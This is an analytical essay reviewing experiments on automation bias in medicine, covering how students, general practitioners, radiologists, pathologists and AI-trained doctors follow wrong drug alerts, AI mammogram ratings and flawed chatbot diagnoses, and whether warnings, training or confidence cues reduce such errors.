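*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, either with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The experiment measured how far students took ChatGPT's advice. This is a useful measure of influence, but a warning could reduce it by making students reject correct diagnoses. Another experiment on the list tested a disclaimer, among other remedies, on people who received wrong advice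 from a language model about law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. It measured excessive and appropriate reliance separately, so readers can tell whether a disclaimer prevents errors or just discourages people from using the advice.

Such a test is difficult to run with experienced professionals because it needs many participants. Suppose that unwarned people follow 65% of wrong advice and a warning reduces this to 55%. If each participant receives one piece of wrong advice, an experiment needs about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. McGuirl and Sarter had 15 pilots in each group. Researchers can use fewer people by giving each of them more wrong advice, but participants who notice the mistakes then learn from experience that the aid can fail, including those in the unwarned group.

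## Prescribing with drug alerts that are sometimes wrong

Drug alerts are among the decision aids that doctors see most often. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software warns of any problems it finds, such as two medicines that interact dangerously. Lyell and colleagues tested what happens when such alerts are wrong, using an electronic prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. All the students heard that the alerts had occasionally been incorrect and that they should always double-check. The experiment gave each student several false alerts and measured how often students made the same mistake with no aid, which few of the other experiments did.

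### The prescribing task

Each student worked through nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. The others were safe. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

In three of the scenarios, the software flagged only the dangerous medicine. In another three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the students had no alerts, and the researchers told them so. The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios to these three conditions.

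After the student entered the order, an alert appeared, and she had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it. The alert linked to the medicine's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, so she could check it with one click and some reading. Withholding the safe medicine counted as a commission error.

The warning described the alerts as "highly accurate", but the study used three correct alerts and three false ones. A student who believed the briefing had good reason to expect any given alert to be right.

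### How many errors the false alerts caused

| | No aid | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

Students withheld the safe medicine in 229 of 356 scenarios with a false alert, compared with 24 of 324 with no aid. Subtracting the baseline gives:

64.3% − 7.4% = 56.9 percentage points

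The false alerts therefore account for almost nine-tenths of these errors, and they made the error about 8.7 times as likely.

The error rates are easy to confuse with the differences between conditions. Lyell and colleagues report in their abstract that participants made commission errors of 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7%, but these figures are the differences from the baseline in the three types of scenario. A later paper, *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, wrongly gives 86.6% as the error rate when the aid was inaccurate and 58.8% as the rate when it was accurate. The students made 86.6% more prescribing errors of all kinds with incorrect alerts than with no aid, and 58.8% fewer with correct ones.

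Correct alerts reduced how often students prescribed the dangerous medicine from about half of scenarios to 8.3%. If we count both kinds of error in the table as equally bad, students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios with no aid, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. The alerts were wrong in half of the aided scenarios, so the average with the aid was 78, which is worse than with no aid. If students had behaved the same way but the alerts had been wrong in only about a third of scenarios, they would have made about as many errors with the aid as without it. If we count only prescriptions of the dangerous medicines, the aid helped slightly even with half of its alerts wrong, since students prescribed them in 43% of aided scenarios and 49% of unaided ones.

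The researchers also varied how demanding the task was. Some scenarios listed eight medicines instead of three, and in others the software interrupted students with a dose calculation while they were reading drug information. Neither change significantly affected how often students followed false alerts. The rates were 69% in the simple scenarios, 59% in those with interruptions and 64% in those with eight medicines.

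However, students working without an aid withheld the safe medicine more often in complex scenarios (12.5%) than in simple ones (3.3%). The errors attributable to the false alert therefore fell from 66 percentage points in simple scenarios to 52 in complex ones. This does not support the idea that people rely more on an aid when the work gets harder, although the simple scenarios may already have been hard, since unaided students missed 46% of the dangerous medicines in them.

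### Whether students opened the drug reference

The computer logged every use of the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these logs in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, for the six scenarios per student that had no interruption. The analysis explains the earlier result but does not replicate it, because it used the same 120 students.

| Opened the entry for the flagged medicine | False alerts | Medicine withheld |
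|---|---|---|
| Yes | 111 | 51 (46%) |
| No | 116 | 96 (83%) |
| All | 227 | 147 (65%) |

Each student should have seen two false alerts in these scenarios, or 240 in all, but only 227 appeared. In the other 13 cases the student seems never to have entered the order for the medicine, so nothing triggered the alert. The 2017 figures include 13 more commission errors for the same scenarios, which suggests that the researchers first counted these students as obeying alerts they had never seen. Unaided students also left out the safe medicine in about 8% of these scenarios, so subtracting that baseline rate removes errors of this kind.

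About half the time, the students did not double-check the alert as instructed, even though it linked to the right page. If all of them had opened the page and erred as often as those who did, the error rate would have fallen from 65% to 46%. The actual drop might have been smaller, because students who skipped the page might have read it less carefully if made to open it. Like the engineering students who looked at the contrary evidence but missed it, many people followed wrong advice with that evidence on the screen.

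The reference entries contained the information the students needed. Many who overrode a false alert cited the reference, and one wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information".

Among students who opened at least one entry in the reference, those who obeyed the false alert also spent less of their time reading it (23.6%) than those who kept the medicine (29.7%). The difference is roughly ten seconds in a typical simple scenario and 20 seconds in a complex one.

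Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. That is plausible for students who never opened the entry, but longer reading could also be a result of noticing that the alert was wrong. A student who saw that the entry contradicted the alert would probably spend longer making sure, as the engineering students who caught a wrong diagnosis did. The reading times also include time spent on every medicine, and the software failed to record usable times for about a fifth of the scenarios.

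The alerts also affected which medicines students checked. Students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios with no aid, compared with 15% when the software flagged a safe medicine instead. Each list contained one dangerous medicine, and a correct alert always identified it, so some students may have dealt with the flagged medicine and assumed the rest were fine.

In 2018 the same group used this experiment to test whether people rely on alerts because the task overloads them. Students who missed dangerous medicines had a significantly lower cognitive load (mental effort) than those who caught them. Cognitive load did not differ between students who obeyed false alerts and those who resisted them. Overload is therefore a poor explanation for the missed medicines, but why students obeyed the false alerts remains unclear. A student who misunderstands the entry may work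 just as hard as one who reads it correctly.

### General practitioners who answered first

For her doctorate, Goddard tested 26 general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service, and she published the results with two colleagues in 2014. The doctors had between 2 and 40 years' clinical experience, with an average of 16.

Each doctor read 20 short cases online and typed a prescription for each. A simulated aid then recommended a treatment, and the doctor could keep or change the first answer. The advice was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. An information page told every doctor that some of the answers might be incorrect. Goddard added this notice during ethical review, so that nobody would come away believing the wrong advice. She doesn't mention any instruction to check the advice.

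The doctors were right in 50.4% of cases before the advice and 58.3% after it. They corrected a wrong prescription 68 times and abandoned a right one 27 times. Those 27 cases, called negative consultations, were 5.2% of the 520, which Goddard gives as the rate of automation bias.

That rate is far below 64.3% partly because most of the 520 cases came with correct advice. Goddard also gives the rate per piece of wrong advice, which is 27 of 156, or 17.3%. Overall, the doctors were right about half the time before receiving advice. If the same was true in the cases with wrong advice, they started with about 79 right answers and abandoned about 34% of them.

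By the same measure, we estimate that false alerts led the students to get wrong about 61% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. Without an alert, they would have prescribed the safe medicine 92.6% of the time, and the false alerts reduced this by 56.9 percentage points.

| How the errors are counted | General practitioners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Per case with the aid | 5.2% | 33% |
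| Per piece of wrong advice | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Per right answer at risk (estimated) | about 34% | about 61% |

The published figures, 5.2% and 64.3%, differ by a factor of 12. Counting both experiments the same way reduces this to a little under two, so most of the gap comes from the difference in counting.

It can't explain the whole difference, and the rest could have several causes. The doctors were more experienced and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. To change that answer, they had to type a new prescription, whereas a student could follow an alert just by removing a medicine. Goddard's aid was also right more often, though neither group knew how often its aid was right. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show that experience protects doctors from following wrong advice.

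The doctors' results provide only weak evidence that experience protects against wrong advice. Doctors with more years of practice changed their answers less often (a correlation of −0.61), but more and less experienced doctors did not differ significantly in negative consultations, where a doctor switches from a right answer to a wrong one after advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that discusses Goddard's result, points out that experienced users may also gain less from an aid because they are reluctant to change their answers. In Goddard's data, experience was not significantly related to accuracy after the advice.

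The doctors seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. Under the same assumption about their first answers, they corrected about 38% of their wrong answers after correct advice and abandoned about 34% of their right answers after wrong advice. Afterwards, nine of the 26 described the advice as reliable, although almost a third of it was wrong. Four called it unreliable, but all four had changed some of their answers, and two had made at least one negative consultation.

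The study tested what the doctors already knew more than whether they checked the advice, because they could not reread the case after seeing the advice and the simulator had no built-in drug reference. Doctors were more often unsure of their first answer when they switched, so doubt may also explain some of the 27 changes. The sample was also small and self-selected. Goddard aimed for 72 participants, but a mailing to about 3,000 doctors brought only 23 to the study's website, and only 26 finished, even with appeals through personal contacts.

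### Whether withholding a drug is the cautious choice

The students who obeyed a false alert could argue that they were being careful. Prescribing a dangerous medicine can kill a patient, while a doctor who omits a medicine can usually add it later. The simulation did not let students postpone the decision or phone a pharmacist, and the instructions told them to omit any medicine that seemed to contain an error. A student who could not check an alert and believed the alerts were highly accurate would have been right to remove the medicine.

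But the students could check the handbook. In about two-thirds of the errors in the 2019 analysis (96 of 147), they removed the medicine without opening its entry. The argument is stronger for the other 51, since a student might read the entry, find no problem and still worry that the software had information missing from the handbook. Even then, the student was disregarding an explicit instruction to follow the handbook if the two disagreed.

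The students' other decisions in the same scenarios are harder to explain as caution. They withheld the safe medicine in 64% of the scenarios but prescribed the dangerous one in 78%, far more often than with no aid. A generally cautious person would have become warier of both medicines, or at least checked both, but these students were cautious only about the one the software had flagged.

Leaving out a medicine can also do serious harm. A patient at high risk of a blood clot may die without a drug to prevent one. Lyell and colleagues call the withheld medicines necessary, but they had a pharmacist rate only the harm from prescribing the dangerous medicines, so we can't compare the harm from the two kinds of mistake.

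Caution may still have raised the 64% rate, much as a readiness to act may have raised the rate for false engine-fire warnings. Working doctors frequently override drug alerts, so they might obey fewer false alerts than the students did but also ignore more genuine ones. Only seven of the 120 students had any training with electronic prescribing systems, so few of them had learned to dismiss alerts as a nuisance.

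Goddard's experiment shows that people follow wrong advice even when it is not the cautious option. In one case, a young man had a swollen elbow, a fever and other signs of infection. The right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a suitable painkiller. The prepared wrong answers were ibuprofen and two similar drugs, which would have eased the pain but left the infection untreated.

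## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong readings

A radiologist who doubts an AI's rating of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually has only the image to check it against, whereas a doctor who doubts a drug alert can look up the drug. The radiologist has to rely on her own reading of the image, so if experience protects people from wrong advice, experienced radiologists should follow wrong ratings less often than inexperienced ones.

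### Mammograms with a wrong rating attached

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, while a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

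| Experience | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and times come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which probably include all experience in radiology.

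When the aid's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more often than the inexperienced ones, by about 26 percentage points. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 38 points, so the advantage is probably real, although there were only five very experienced radiologists. Even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The moderately experienced group's five-point advantage over the inexperienced group could easily be chance.

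All three percentages for wrong suggestions match 11 mammograms per reader (24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55) and none matches 12, so the researchers may have left one mammogram out of this analysis.

The error rates after a wrong suggestion were therefore about 80%, 75% and 55%. These are upper limits on the commission error rates, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, so some of the errors may reflect harder mammograms. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% correct to 20%, but it could explain more of the smaller fall among the very experienced radiologists.

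The radiologists had some reason to trust the system, since copying every suggestion would have given the right answer on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Combining the results for correct and incorrect suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they rejected many correct ones. The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

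The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. The study's abstract does not report this difference for suggestions that were too low, which may be more dangerous because they can lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer.

Neither the abstract nor the two press accounts mention anyone warning the radiologists that the system could be wrong. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of experience, but it shouldn't count as evidence about readers who have been warned. Dratsch told AuntMinnie that showing the system's confidence, explaining its reasoning and making users feel accountable might help, but his experiment tested none of these.

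Pesapane and colleagues tested heat maps as a way to explain an AI's ratings in a study in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, breast radiologists read mammograms without AI, with an AI's ratings, and with ratings plus heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

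The heat maps did not stop radiologists from following wrong AI ratings. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists may have misinterpreted the patterns. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced a rating, but the AI can focus on the right spot and still misjudge it. A shift of one category is a subtle error, so radiologists might respond differently to a blatant one.

### False prompts and missing prompts

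Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software, marks areas of a mammogram for the reader to look at more closely and judge. It can fail by marking a harmless area or by leaving a cancer unmarked. In a British trial, 50 film readers read 180 patients' mammograms with and without CAD. The trainers told them how often to expect prompts, showed them examples of inappropriate ones and told them to look at the films before the prompts, so the readers had been warned mainly about false prompts.

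In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues then gave 20 of these readers 60 new cases. Thirty contained cancer, and the software had failed to mark 20 of those cancers. The researchers did not tell the readers that the software would miss far more cancers than before. Another 19 readers later examined the same cases without CAD. Both groups decided whether to recall each patient for further tests.

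| Patients recalled | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer unmarked, but marks elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

False marks did not lead to more unnecessary recalls. Readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled slightly fewer healthy patients with false marks than readers without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. But when CAD left a cancer unmarked, readers using it missed the cancer 79% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without it.

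The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with CAD recalled fewer patients in every row of the table, even when the software had correctly marked the cancer, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That probably explains only part of the result, since the gap was 25 points for cancers with no marks but nine for correctly marked ones. Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see on a mammogram, but without them the gap for cancers with no marks was still 21 points.

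The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In the original trial, a third of all patients had cancer, but only 8% to 25% of those without marks did, depending on the set. In the new set, a third of the patients without marks had cancer. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

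The warning had prepared readers for false prompts, which did little harm, but missing prompts did much more. Similarly, in the life-support experiments, experience of one kind of failure didn't protect people from another. The CAD result doesn't prove that the warning caused the difference, because every reader had received it.

A second analysis, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), compared the same readers with and without CAD, which removes the problem of unlike groups. It used data from the original trial and examined the areas that readers had marked on 45 of the less obvious cancer cases. A false prompt made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark a harmless area. But readers could mark an area and still rate it as harmless, so the closer equivalent of a commission error is the increase in areas they rated suspicious enough to justify a recall,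 which was only 4.9 points.

When the software had not correctly marked a cancer, readers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to identify it as suspicious. This effect is in the same direction as the 2004 result but much smaller. All the patients in this analysis had cancer, so it also can't show how often false prompts lead to the recall of healthy women.

In the 2008 analysis, correct prompts helped less accurate readers find cancers, but seemed to make the most accurate 10–20% of readers more likely to miss cancers of moderate difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these readers may have seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a slightly suspicious area made them less worried about it. The analysis was exploratory, and it ranked readers by accuracy rather than years of practice, so it doesn't contradict the advantage that Dratsch found for experienced radiologists.

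A reader can miss a cancer that the software didn't mark without being careless. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, point out that dismissing false prompts takes time and attention, which leaves less for the rest of the image. A reader might also notice a borderline sign and wait to see whether the software marks it. The procedure for using CAD told readers not to reverse a decision to recall a patient because a prompt was missing, but that rule cannot help a reader who has put off deciding.

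Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that readers search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave a negative result, and readers looked at these cases less. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, may describe the same experiment. Its ten British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience. If the experiments are the same, long experience again left readers vulnerable. It is not clear what the readers knew about the AI's errors.

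These experiments do not show that AI makes breast screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) rates the evidence that wrong AI output harms image reading as preliminary, because it comes from single studies or ones with limited designs. The evidence of benefit is stronger. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. An AI that makes few mistakes can improve screening even if readers catch only a small share of those mistakes.

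### Pathologists and an AI's own mistakes

Most of these experiments planted the errors or selected cases to contain many of them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the errors that a working AI made on its own. Their 28 participants were pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates on screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In describing their methods, the researchers mention no warning that the AI could be wrong.

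An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), a pathologist who had been right without it switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI, a change called a negative consultation. In 29 others, a pathologist who had been wrong switched to the right side with the AI's help.

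The AI still reduced the average error in the estimates, from about 14 percentage points to about 12. The average can improve slightly even if more changes at the threshold are harmful than helpful, and the difference between 38 and 29 could be chance. Some changes would probably have happened anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

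The 7% is not directly comparable with the 55–80% error rates in the Dratsch experiment, because Rosbach divided by all the estimates, including those where the AI was right. On that basis, the radiologists' errors after wrong suggestions would be about 22% of all their ratings in the main test. Converting the 7% to a share of wrong advice is harder, because Rosbach does not report how often the AI was on the wrong side of 25%. If this happened on five of the 20 images, the pathologists received 140 pieces of wrong advice and made a harmful change after 27% of them. The 7% also leaves out pathologists who were already wrong on their own, while the radiologists' error rates may include mistakes they would have made without the AI.

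The definition of an error also differed between the two groups. A radiologist was wrong if she chose any category but the correct one. If the AI's advice lowered a pathologist's estimate from a correct 60% to 30%, that did not count as an error because both figures are above the threshold, but a move from 24% to 26% could count.

Natural mistakes also tend to occur on different images from planted mistakes. An AI is more likely to fail on a difficult image, such as one with poor staining, and a pathologist may well misread that image without the AI, in which case there is no correct answer for the AI to overturn. An experimenter, however, can attach a wrong rating to an image that most readers would get right.

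Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The agreement means little unless the aids in those studies gave wrong advice about as often as theirs did.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 negative consultations out of 280 with the countdown and 19 out of 280 without it. In these errors, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 errors in each condition and a wide spread among them, this difference could be due to chance.

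There is better evidence that time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. Rosbach scored reliance from 0, for keeping the original estimate, to 1, for adopting the AI's. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, the reliance score fell by about 0.06 with each step up. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. The score also doesn't distinguish between following correct advice and following wrong advice, so, as with Goddard's general practitioners, lower reliance doesn't show that the more experienced made fewer commission errors.

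## Doctors trained in AI literacy and wrong chatbot diagnoses

Most of the warnings in these experiments took no more than a few minutes. Ihsan Qazi, a professor at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, and his colleagues tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. It counts as a warning because teaching doctors to evaluate a chatbot's answers involves telling them that some are wrong. It was also much longer than Skitka's lesson on automation bias for her students.

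A chatbot can give reasons for its diagnosis, and a doctor can check those reasons against the patient's notes. That makes checking easier than it was for the radiologists, but a fluent argument can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### The trial in Pakistan

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its results first appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal *NEJM AI* published them in April 2026. The average scores seem to have stayed the same, judging by two physicians' accounts of the journal version: Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, and Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

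Forty-four doctors took part, in person or by video call. Doctors with only provisional registration were eligible, so some may have been recent graduates. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, both or neither. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left all six unaltered for the rest.

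*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry on MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them. In an example Bihorac gives from the trial's supplement, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, which the doctors had never received. The doctors could have caught this error by rereading the case.

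| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals come from the preprint. Before the researchers' statistical adjustments, the differences between the averages were smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points.

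The two rows largely measure the same thing. Doctors earn reasoning points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, and proposing sensible next steps. But according to MedPath, the most accurate first choice earns 18 points, while each other item earns at most one. If doctors could earn one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence on each of three diagnoses, the first choice makes up 18 of the 30 points available and accounts for about three-quarters of the 11.6-point gap. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the first choice two points, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The final score therefore depends much more on whether the doctor named the right disease than it would have under the original plan.

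The spread of the scores suggests that few answers earned half marks, which were given for a reasonable but less accurate first choice. If every answer had earned either full marks or none, the standard deviation for an average of 76.1% would be about 42.6 points, and the preprint's figure is 42.5. Many half marks would have made it noticeably smaller. The percentages are therefore very close to the share of first choices that were right, roughly 100 of 132 with the altered advice and 119 of 132 without.

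### Estimating the effect of each wrong recommendation

These figures average over all six cases, although only three contained planted errors, and they include doctors who never opened the advice, so none of them is a commission error rate. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

We can still roughly estimate the effect in the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, where it was twice the average across all six. If the errors also affected only the 70% of doctors who consulted ChatGPT, we can divide that difference by 0.7 to get the effect on those doctors.

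| Increase in wrong first choices | From plain averages | From adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Over all six cases | 14 points | 18 points |
| Per flawed case | 29 points | 37 points |
| Per flawed case, doctors who consulted ChatGPT | 41 points | 52 points |

The estimates in the last row are fairly close to the 57 points that false drug alerts added to the medical students' error rate. They could be too low, because a doctor who consulted ChatGPT on one case may have ignored it on another. They could also be too high, because a doctor who caught one planted error may have stopped trusting the correct recommendations, or spent so long checking that she had less time for other cases. The calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting mistakes to the flawed cases.

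The baselines also differ, since the students' came from scenarios with no alerts, whereas Qazi compared wrong advice with advice that was presumably mostly right. Some of the gap in Qazi may therefore reflect help that the group given wrong advice missed, rather than harm from the errors. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't separate the two or show whether doctors were better off with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none.

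Other research suggests that wrong advice itself does harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 111 novice medical students that included a group without AI explanations. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Experienced clinicians may respond differently, but Bihorac also describes a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which systematically biased predictions from an AI that was not a chatbot lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points from the clinicians' unaided baseline.

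### What the course achieved

Every doctor in Qazi's trial had taken the AI literacy course, so, as Bihorac recognises, we can't tell how much it helped. Supporting Ashoo's claim that the training "made no difference in automation bias" would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

The course might even have increased the number of errors. It taught doctors how to get good answers from a chatbot and judge them, and someone who has just spent 20 hours learning to use a tool may be more inclined to use it. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning doctors to take the course before or after the test. They would also need to count how often each group accepted correct advice, since a course that merely put doctors off chatbots would reduce commission errors too.

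The trial shows that wrong chatbot answers can still mislead doctors after a long course that includes practice in evaluating answers. The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot and had other references available. This result is more worrying than the errors that Skitka's students made after her short lesson, because a hospital could hardly give most of its staff much more than 20 hours of training.

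### Average accuracy and a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested whether on-screen information could help doctors who already had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the recommendations for both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases.

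One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues when they opened the panel. The first cue was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was an estimate of how likely the recommendation for that case was to be right, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the scores to set the rating. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT normally got 90% of test questions right, for example, an average confidence of 85% would produce a red light and 95% an orange one. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so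 only two of the scores came from a system other than the one being rated.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from very small to large. The researchers planned for 50 participants but ended up with 72. This is harmless if they simply found more volunteers, but it weakens the evidence if they looked at early results before deciding to continue.

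The two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group with error-free advice, so the 7.6-point gain from the cues can't be read as undoing about half of the 14.0-point loss that wrong advice caused in the first trial. The 7.6 points also average over correct and incorrect recommendations. If the whole gain came from the cases with incorrect recommendations, it averaged about 15 points in those cases, but some of it may have come from doctors accepting correct advice more readily when the light was green.

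### Whether the warning or the information helped

The average-accuracy figure is a general warning, the same for every case. The traffic light gives a confidence level for each case, a kind of cue that had already helped pilots using an icing aid. Doctors saw either both cues or neither, so the trial can't show which one produced the gain.

The traffic light seems more likely to have helped than the average figure, which probably overstated how reliable the advice was. The researchers had made half of the advice wrong, whereas a modern chatbot is right far more than half the time on standard medical questions. On its own, such a figure could have led doctors to follow more of the errors.

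Separating the effects of the two cues would take four groups: one with neither cue, one for each cue alone and one with both. It would also take many more doctors. If each cue contributed half of the 7.6-point gain, researchers would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting either contribution, based on the precision of this trial. An easier first step would be to compare results by the colour of the light. If the light caused the gain, the gain should be largest where a red light accompanied a wrong recommendation. If the cues simply made doctors more suspicious, doctors should also have rejected more correct recommendations.

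Calling the light a warning is also somewhat misleading. A red light means that other models rated the diagnosis as doubtful, which is new evidence about the patient as well as the software. A doctor could improve her score by following the light without checking anything herself. She would then be relying on the light instead of the chatbot, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis might mislead her even more than the chatbot alone.

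That situation is probably more common in practice than it was in the trial. The researchers planted errors that contradicted the case, which a second model has a good chance of spotting when it reads the case afresh. Models' own mistakes are harder for other models to catch, because systems trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.1 is especially likely to agree with its own errors. The pathology experiment on an AI's natural mistakes raised a similar problem with planted errors. The 7.6-point gain may therefore overstate how much this kind of light would help in a hospital.

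### Doctors who read the chatbot's sources

Some medical chatbots display passages from textbooks and guidelines so that doctors can check an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a chatbot on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty had practised for at least ten years since completing specialist training. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians gave an initial answer, saw the chatbot's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

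The chatbot made its own mistakes, and the invitation did not mention that some of the chatbot's answers would be wrong. The experiment therefore tests doctors who had to inspect the evidence but received no specific warning.

With the chatbot's advice, the doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On 48 occasions, a doctor started with the right answer and the chatbot gave a wrong one. The doctor abandoned the right answer on 17 of these (35%, 95% confidence interval about 22% to 49%).

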